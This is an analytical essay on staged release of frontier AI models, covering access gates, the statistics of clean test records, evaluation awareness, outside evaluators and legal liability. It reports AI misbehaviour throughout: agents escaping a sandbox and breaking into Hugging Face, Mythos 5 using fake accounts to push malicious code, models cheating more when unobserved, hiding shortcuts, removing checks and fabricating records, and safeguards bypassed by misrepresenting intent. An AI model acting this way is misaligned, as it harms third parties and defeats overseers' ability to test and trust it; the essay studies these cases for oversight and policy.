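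Schneier also argued that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel, and are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial control systems and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply what the model lacks. Specialists in those fields could do the same for defenders, and Schneier thought that 50 companies couldn't replace them. Anthropic's June expansion partly addressed this concern by adding power, water and healthcare organisations. Schneier also wanted funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

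Other governments had a similar complaint. According to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*, no European government had access to Mythos Preview on 4 May, and the White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's proposal to give access to about 70 more organisations. Germany's central bank argued that without the model, European banks couldn't realistically test their defences against an attacker who had it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access about four weeks later, after what The Next Web called contentious negotiations.

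India's finance minister compared the threat from Mythos to a war, according to Kumar's April report, *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (2026). The Indian Express reported on 7 June that Anthropic had given access to several Indian agencies, including CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. But in mid-July the government was still negotiating for access, and CERT-In was testing with substitutes that offered about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).

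Wider access would not have solved everything. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, warned in April that immediate broad access could itself endanger banks, because the model's output might overwhelm incident response teams. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that the defensive benefit of AI goes to those who can access, afford and operate the most capable systems. A general release provides access but does not help organisations afford or operate these systems.

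Safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial frontier models, submitting large volumes of real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, thinks such restrictions may be making people less safe.

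Hugging Face itself denied that this was an argument against safeguards. It advised having a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. Trusted access could also have helped, but only if Hugging Face had obtained it beforehand. Even Anthropic's newer programme, which aims to approve incident responders in two days, would be slow for a company already under attack.

### What happened to firms without access

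In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) measured the effect of early access by comparing large firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This supports the claim that the restricted release opened a gap between countries, although Anthropic didn't choose its partners at random and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

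The study also found a benefit for firms outside the programme, which didn't have Mythos, because some independent researchers shifted their effort to those firms' software. Such researchers earn bounties for reporting flaws, and they now had to compete with Mythos when they searched the Glasswing firms' code. Those who had previously worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

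It is less clear that early access reduced attacks. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but they don't show that attackers did less damage or turned to firms without early access.

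### Danger as advertising

A company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous also tells customers how powerful the model is. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play". Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the unfiltered model raised false alarms. The security company Aisle reproduced many of the published discoveries with older, cheaper models that anyone could use.

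Aisle's result weakens the claim that Mythos was unique at finding flaws. It is much weaker evidence about exploiting them, as Schneier acknowledged, and Anthropic restricted the model mainly because it could exploit them. Mosk cites a later government evaluation, by CAISI, in which Mythos Preview scored well above the strongest public models at developing working exploits. The danger was real in this case, but until then the public had to rely on the word of a company that gained from the publicity.

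### Downloadable weights

Users of a hosted model depend on its developer and the developer's government, even when access is wide. In June, the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline for Anthropic's customers for 18 days. Anyone with downloaded weights could have kept working. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues from India that open weights end a dependence that lets one government "switch off national capability overnight".

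More than 270 companies and organisations had signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) by early August. The signatories argue that outsiders with the weights can examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. A hospital could run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and competition would bring down prices.

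Many signatories would profit from this. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many supporters want to weaken OpenAI's and Anthropic's hold on the market. OpenAI signed too, but the New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that it was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. This makes the number of signatures less impressive, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

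The letter concedes the main objection, that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Suppose that two weeks after a model's release, attackers discover a harmful use that causes $1 million of damage a week. If the developer hosts the model and blocks that use after another two weeks, the damage is $2 million. If attackers have the weights and the model stays useful to them for the rest of the year, the damage is $50 million. The expected damage would be equal only if such a discovery were 25 times less likely with the open model. Outsiders may well develop a better safeguard in the meantime, but attackers will run their copies without it.

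The objection is weaker for a model that adds little to what people can already download. In July, even recent open models such as Kimi K3 were far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to The Decoder. This gap lowers the risk of releasing the weights of such models, but it also weakens the letter's claim that open models give defenders capabilities comparable to those of advanced attackers.

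### Whether staging is superfluous

One reason given in 2024 to doubt the need for staged release, though not to favour openness in general, was that single releases rarely advanced the frontier much, so there was little to gain from smoothing such small jumps. On this view, staging would also be superfluous if a developer did everything else well, which meant finding dangerous capabilities before release, leaving a margin for error, making its safeguards hard to defeat, and monitoring use. Even on this view, though, no developer yet did all of this very well, and staging mattered more where testing and safeguards were weak. It would also matter more once fairly small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible.

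The premise about small jumps held up poorly in 2026, at least for hacking. Schneier gives Anthropic's figures for attacks on Firefox, and Willison quotes results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve turning known flaws into working attacks. Mosk reports CAISI's scores on ExploitBench, a similar test.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on Firefox | 181 | No figure | 2 (previous flagship) |
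| ExploitGym tasks solved | 157 | 120 | Fewer than 15 (Opus 4.6 and 4.7) |
| ExploitBench score | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 (Opus 4.8) |

Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but had a smaller lead over GPT-5.5, so the jump looks larger within one company than across the industry. Many releases still fit the 2024 argument's premise. Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than Opus 4.6, partly because it often gave up early, and its hacking skills would have been little reason to stage its release. But a developer needs to test each model to learn whether it is an exception. The 2024 argument therefore supports brief staging or none for most models, along with a gate that can identify exceptions like Mythos Preview.

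The other conditions don't hold either, since OpenAI's tests missed some failures and Astra's refusals were incomplete. The argument therefore implies that staging was more valuable in 2026 than in 2024.

### Evidence that could change a supporter's mind

OpenAI supports wide release, but with limits. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it argues that AI at roughly the level of November 2025 "should diffuse everywhere", with minimal additional regulation for most developers and open models, but that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it. Its earlier statement on safety also allows for limiting a model to trusted users if the risks become unacceptable. OpenAI has since done this for advanced hacking, and in August it slowed the scaling of its models while it strengthened its safeguards.

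For someone who values learning from use, the best evidence would be a record of the release stage at which people first noticed each serious failure. If staff and selected partners caught nearly all of them, an early public release would teach developers little and expose many people to harm. If most appeared only after a public launch, long partner stages would mainly delay finding them.

The fairness objection depends partly on whether attackers turn to organisations that are still waiting for access. Comparing successful attacks on those organisations before and during a pre-release window would help settle that. The comparison wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to a private company making the choice at all. That person could accept a delay only if the public had some say in it.

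Developers need to gather evidence about a model before releasing its weights, because afterwards it's too late to act on it and modified copies are hard to trace. OpenAI's safety statement recommends considering how a malicious person could alter a model, including by retraining it. A developer could have a red team retrain the model as a malicious person might, then compare the result with the best model already available to download. If the retrained model made serious attacks much easier, a supporter of open weights would have a strong reason to wait.

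## Whether the tests at a gate show what matters

All four views rely on tests at some point. A developer or regulator deciding whether a model passes a gate has to judge from a limited number of trials how it will behave in a far larger number of real uses. People disagree about how far to trust that judgement, but part of the answer can be calculated.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all tasks, and a tester picks *n* of those tasks at random. The chance that the model gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 5%, for example, 100 clean trials in a row would happen only about 0.6% of the time, so a tester who saw such a run could reasonably conclude that the rate was lower. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't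 rule out solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

A tester who sees one failure needs about 475 trials, instead of 300, to rule out a failure rate above 1%. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the failure, the count starts again from zero, preferably with new tasks.

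The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm each failure does and how many people use the model. At 10 million tasks a day, one failure in 100,000 means 100 failures a day, which is a minor problem if the model writes clumsy emails but a serious one if it deletes databases.

The same arithmetic applies to the gate decisions of 2026. Astra never tried to attack the security systems around its test, but a clean result on a set of 100 tasks would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. If each hour counts as a trial, the true rate could still be as high as one jailbreak every 330 hours or so, which is about eight weeks of full-time work for one equally skilled attacker.

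### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the tester draws tasks from the same mix that the model will be given after the gate, and that the trials are independent. Rewordings of one request are not independent, so 300 of them provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

The first assumption fails when people use a model in new ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, and gives an example from inside the company. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it applied the instruction to the monitoring system's notifications too. Few testers would have thought to check for this. OpenAI studies how its staff use models partly to catch such failures, but its researchers' work has little in common with work in a hospital or an accounts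 department.

Updates can also make a gate's test results out of date. In May 2026, a month after Mythos Preview launched, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts is a small sample, since a model that failed all ten could still have a success rate of about one in four. AISI also capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text), although it had used up to 100 million in other experiments and thought larger budgets would probably improve the results. A user who uses more computing than the tester did may therefore get a more capable system than the one that passed the gate.

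The arithmetic also needs a definition of failure. In Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, but no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached the next biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision.

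Deliberate attackers are the hardest case, because they don't pick tasks at random. Suppose each attempt to get round a model's safeguards has a 1% chance of success, a rate that 300 clean trials can't rule out. Someone who makes 300 attempts then has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, since they learn from each refusal.

### The audit office's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario involving a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid, then tried to get a usable plan from each.

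Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, deleted information or suspended accounts. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the investigators still obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. The investigators checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews, and judged them largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes some errors, such as inaccurate maps and an attack date that didn't match any event. The GAO withheld its prompts and didn't disclose which platform produced which plan.

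Kevin Walsh of the GAO described discussing the agency's more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. The company said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. If the company's count is right, someone can piece together a plan from answers that each look acceptable, and a test that grades answers one at a time would not detect this.

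Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single moment, were too few for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between platforms. The GAO agreed with all three points. Anthropic also noted that there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the tests couldn't show how much the chatbots added to what a person could find out without them. This is the strongest criticism, because capability thresholds are about that added help. The GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope.

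The other companies mostly pointed to later improvements. Google noted that the GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it moderates accounts according to risk and considers paid American accounts, the kind the GAO used, less risky than free or foreign ones. OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators. It also took the requests behind 325 of the responses and reran them on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often. But a real attacker would change the wording after a refusal, so a rerun of old requests is easier for a model to pass than the GAO's test.

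The GAO's four tests can't show how often safeguards fail, but a single success shows that someone can get past them. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get past safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

It may be more useful to measure how long a bypass takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A developer could make this a gate condition by requiring, for example, that a named outside team fail to find a universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours of work. Everyone would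 then know how much effort the model had withstood, though passing wouldn't prove that it was safe.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

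A model can consider the possibility and carry on as before, so the 96% figure doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. But if a tester had to discard every trial in which the model raised the possibility, 300 clean trials would shrink to 12, too few to rule out a failure rate of 22%.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings in a safety test than in comparable real situations. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. The models' written reasoning mentioned being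 tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

Hsu and Arnesen think this happened because the models often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. An experiment supports this explanation. Telling a model the right or wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions, while telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference.

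The study covers only six models, and Hsu and Arnesen could match the test cases to real ones only roughly. OpenAI points out that the models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help a developer choose between two models even if it gives a poor estimate of how often either will fail. But the developer needs a good estimate of that failure rate to decide at a gate whether a model is safe enough.

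A small experiment on an Anthropic model found an error in the more worrying direction, with the model looking safer under test than it otherwise would. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and reports this comparison for only one task.

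If both results hold up, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed safety margin. OpenAI's test made its models look worse than they were, while a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a benchmark could make it look about five times more honest than it was.

Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity. It found signs that the model treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The audit results may therefore be off, but readers don't know in which direction. Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of tests than earlier Google models, according to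 thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which reports evidence both for and against an effect on the model's behaviour.

Capability tests can also mislead if a model recognises them, because it could underperform on purpose and stay below a threshold it should have crossed. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a risk report in which Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

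Developers can also make a test less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A tester who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had more than halved. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

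### Harm during testing

A gate at release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. More than 30 hours later, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. They had become focused on solving the evaluation and were trying to reach information about it. The models responsible had not been released, so no test at release could have prevented the break-in.

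OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring system running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, which would have left more than a day to stop the agents. But OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July, so this result is only modest evidence that the system would catch something new.

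A real incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model used a configuration error to reach the live internet. The isolation had failed again, but the monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the containment.

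Outside testers can cause harm too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

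Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI tested them, but the two disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models' ability to recognise a test. A developer deciding whether to release one of these models would need to know which explanation was right.

These incidents show why it is hard to choose a test environment. A test on the live internet is more realistic, but it can hurt people who never agreed to take part. A sealed simulation protects them but gives the model more signs that it is in a test. A developer can reduce the problem by starting in a sealed environment and adding real connections one at a time, under close monitoring. This requires gates between the stages of testing, well before anyone considers a release.

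### Keeping models internal

By November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking whether their companies should release the next models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough for release. One proposal was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. Some people also wanted to stop training new ones.

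The case for keeping such models internal is that criminals can't misuse a model they can't access, and a developer can monitor a few thousand employees more closely than hundreds of millions of outside users. The public might still benefit from narrower products for science, mathematics or business that don't provide direct access to the model.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since the models behind it were internal. Keeping a model internal protects against misuse by outsiders, but much less against harmful actions the model takes without being asked.

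Internal-only use could also leave the model with less scrutiny, since outside researchers can't examine it and customers can't report its failures. Gates like the one OpenAI has added before staff use would then matter more, and outsiders would need some way to see whether the company follows them.

### More realistic tests and deeper access

Developers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts, with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI takes anonymised conversations from real use and has different models continue from the same point, while another language model simulates any tool responses. This brings the mix of tasks closer to what users do. But more capable models are better at noticing inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, so a new generation may recognise a scenario as artificial even if the previous one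 did not.

OpenAI also uses auditor agents, AI systems with a large computing budget that search for ways to make a model misbehave, adapting after each attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can find a failure that would appear only once in a million ordinary tasks. If it finds nothing, the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because the auditor didn't choose its attempts at random, and how much the result shows depends on how good the auditor is.

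Outside evaluators could make such searches more credible if developers gave them deeper access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Access level | What evaluators can examine | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers to their questions, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
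| 2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| 3 | The model's full internal activity, with the ability to retrain it and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The last row would cover most capability gates, because a gate makes release depend on the results. In practice, evaluators often get something closer to the first level. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Completing 300,000 trials in a week would mean finishing one every two seconds. If each task took an agent hours, thousands would have to run at once.

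Deeper access helps in ways that more trials can't. Evaluators who can see a model's internal activity can look for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use, even when its written output doesn't show this, and those who can retrain the model can look for hidden skills, as developers already do. More time also reduces false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test that gave a surprising result or fix a faulty one.

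Charnock and colleagues also list the drawbacks of this access. Someone with this access could leak trade secrets, learn how to defeat the safeguards or use an unrestricted version of the model for an attack. The developer has to assign staff to supervise the work, and a longer evaluation may delay the release. They think developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a dedicated liaison. Most of the technical tools for examining a model without exposing its secrets are still too inefficient to rely on at scale.

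### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

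Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internal activity, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

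Apollo's terms are the most fully described. It will publish two reports and include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence that supports its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the report.

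Under those terms, readers will at least know that something is missing. But they can't judge a conclusion whose evidence OpenAI has removed, and when a refusal is disclosed, they still don't learn what the employee said. Transluce also can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about.

thezvi welcomed the agreements but didn't think they met Altman's promise. The evaluators are there for short pilots, can't read the company's Slack messages and can speak only to certain people. None of them has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's assignment is also narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour it had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired considered the arrangement a retreat from the pledge, and warned that it would make it easy for the company to hide things.

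OpenAI describes this as a first phase and plans further work with outside evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with more models and deeper access. The second assessment would include information about how test results affect release decisions, which Transluce needs to judge whether a bad result would stop a release.

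## Whether staging makes anyone answerable for harm

A bad test result does little for the people a model later harms unless somebody has to answer for releasing the model anyway. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, those people would need to find out who made the decision and what that person knew, and have a court or another forum that can impose consequences. Staging can help with all of this, but it can also make it harder to tell who is responsible.

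A gate makes a company decide on a specific date whether to accept the risk of releasing a model more widely. Without one, a model can spread gradually from a research team to the whole staff and then to customers, and nobody can say later when the company chose to accept the risk. But a gate can have so many approvers that nobody is answerable for the result, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. OpenAI's gate decisions, for example, involve senior staff, the leadership and a board committee. OpenAI had also given the government the names of the first GPT-5.6 customers. If one of them had caused a disaster, OpenAI and the government could each have blamed the other.

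Staged release also produces test results, partners' reports and records of failures, which show what the developer knew before it moved to the next stage. But the developer holds nearly all of this evidence and sometimes hasn't read it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems without permission. A company that expects a court to read its test reports has a reason to run fewer tests or write vaguer reports.

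Harm is easier to trace while few people have the model. If an attack occurs when only 50 organisations have access, investigators can check every account's logs. But vetting lets a developer pass responsibility to its users. Members of OpenAI's trusted-access programme may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, so OpenAI could blame a member who broke that rule. De Chiara, Manna and Singh, in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled the related question of whether the developer or the operator of an AI system should be liable for its errors. They found that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. A security firm with full logs could monitor it, but a hospital that only gets a list of findings from its contractor couldn't.

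An early stage also leaves time to stop, so a developer that saw a problem while its partners were using the system and continued the release anyway can't say it had no chance to act. If the system passed a gate, though, the developer can tell a court that it ran the tests, consulted experts and met every condition in its published policy. How well that defence works depends on the kind of legal claim.

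### What an early stage does to a legal claim

In a negligence claim, the claimant generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused the damage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A company is careless if it skips a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

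Suppose a failure would do $100 million of damage and a fix costs $200,000. Before anyone outside the company has used the model, the developer reasonably puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. The expected damage is $10,000, so by Hand's test the developer can skip the fix. The developer then learns from the partner stage that the chance is probably closer to 1 in 100. The expected damage is now $1 million, so releasing the same model without the fix would be careless.

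The early stage also matters when a criminal does the harm. A company can often argue that a criminal's independent act broke the link between its conduct and the damage, but this argument is much weaker if the act was foreseeable. A developer whose partners had reported attempts at the same misuse during that stage would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

An absence of harm while only partners have access helps the developer, since it is some evidence that nobody could have foreseen the later harm. As with any clean test record, how much it helps depends on the number and variety of uses. Meeting the developer's own release conditions, or the industry's usual ones, also helps, but a court could still find the developer negligent. Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that tugboat owners could be negligent for not carrying radios even though most of the industry didn't carry them. A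 court could likewise find that a developer met its release conditions but that those conditions were too lenient.

Manufacturers also have a duty to warn of dangers they know or ought to know about, and in many American states that duty continues after the sale. Staging makes the duty easier to meet because the developer knows who has the model and can write to all of them. It may also let the developer argue that it had to warn only the vetted organisation, much as a drug company can often meet its duty by warning the doctor. But a warning to users does not protect a stranger whose systems the model attacks.

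Under strict product liability, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. American courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, and staging by user group can provide evidence that one was. Someone harmed through Mythos 5, for example, could point to the filtered Fable 5, launched the same day, as the safer design. Anthropic would presumably reply that defenders needed the version without the filters.

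Claimants in the United States first have to persuade a court that software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims about the design of a chatbot app go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case didn't produce a verdict on whether the app was defective.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. Supplying a product for free counts as putting it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity, so a free preview for European partners could bring a model under the new rules before its public launch.

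Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This weakens the advantage a developer gets from holding the test results. A company can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was released, although member states may limit this defence. A developer could hardly use this defence if its partners had found the defect during a preview.

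However, the directive has a large gap because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. Hugging Face couldn't have used it to recover the cost of the July attack. Most of the gates of 2026 were introduced because of the danger of cyberattacks, but companies harmed by one still have to rely on contracts and each country's ordinary negligence law.

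### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over that attack on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, failed to follow its internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards.

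IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the state's two claims, one under a law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and the other for creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. Neither is a negligence claim, but Bonta's argument about foreseeability works the same way as it would in a negligence case, and it relies on what OpenAI had learned at earlier stages.

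That argument has some independent support. Rosenbacke and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's finding that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI could reply that noticing the traffic is very different from foreseeing a break-in at another company. A court would have to decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have investigated in May.

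*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. That phrase may help OpenAI in this case, since it suggests that nobody had seen such an attack before, but it would hurt any developer in the next case. After July, every company that tests capable agents knows that they may break out and attack strangers, so one company's failure at an early stage can make a similar harm foreseeable for the whole industry.

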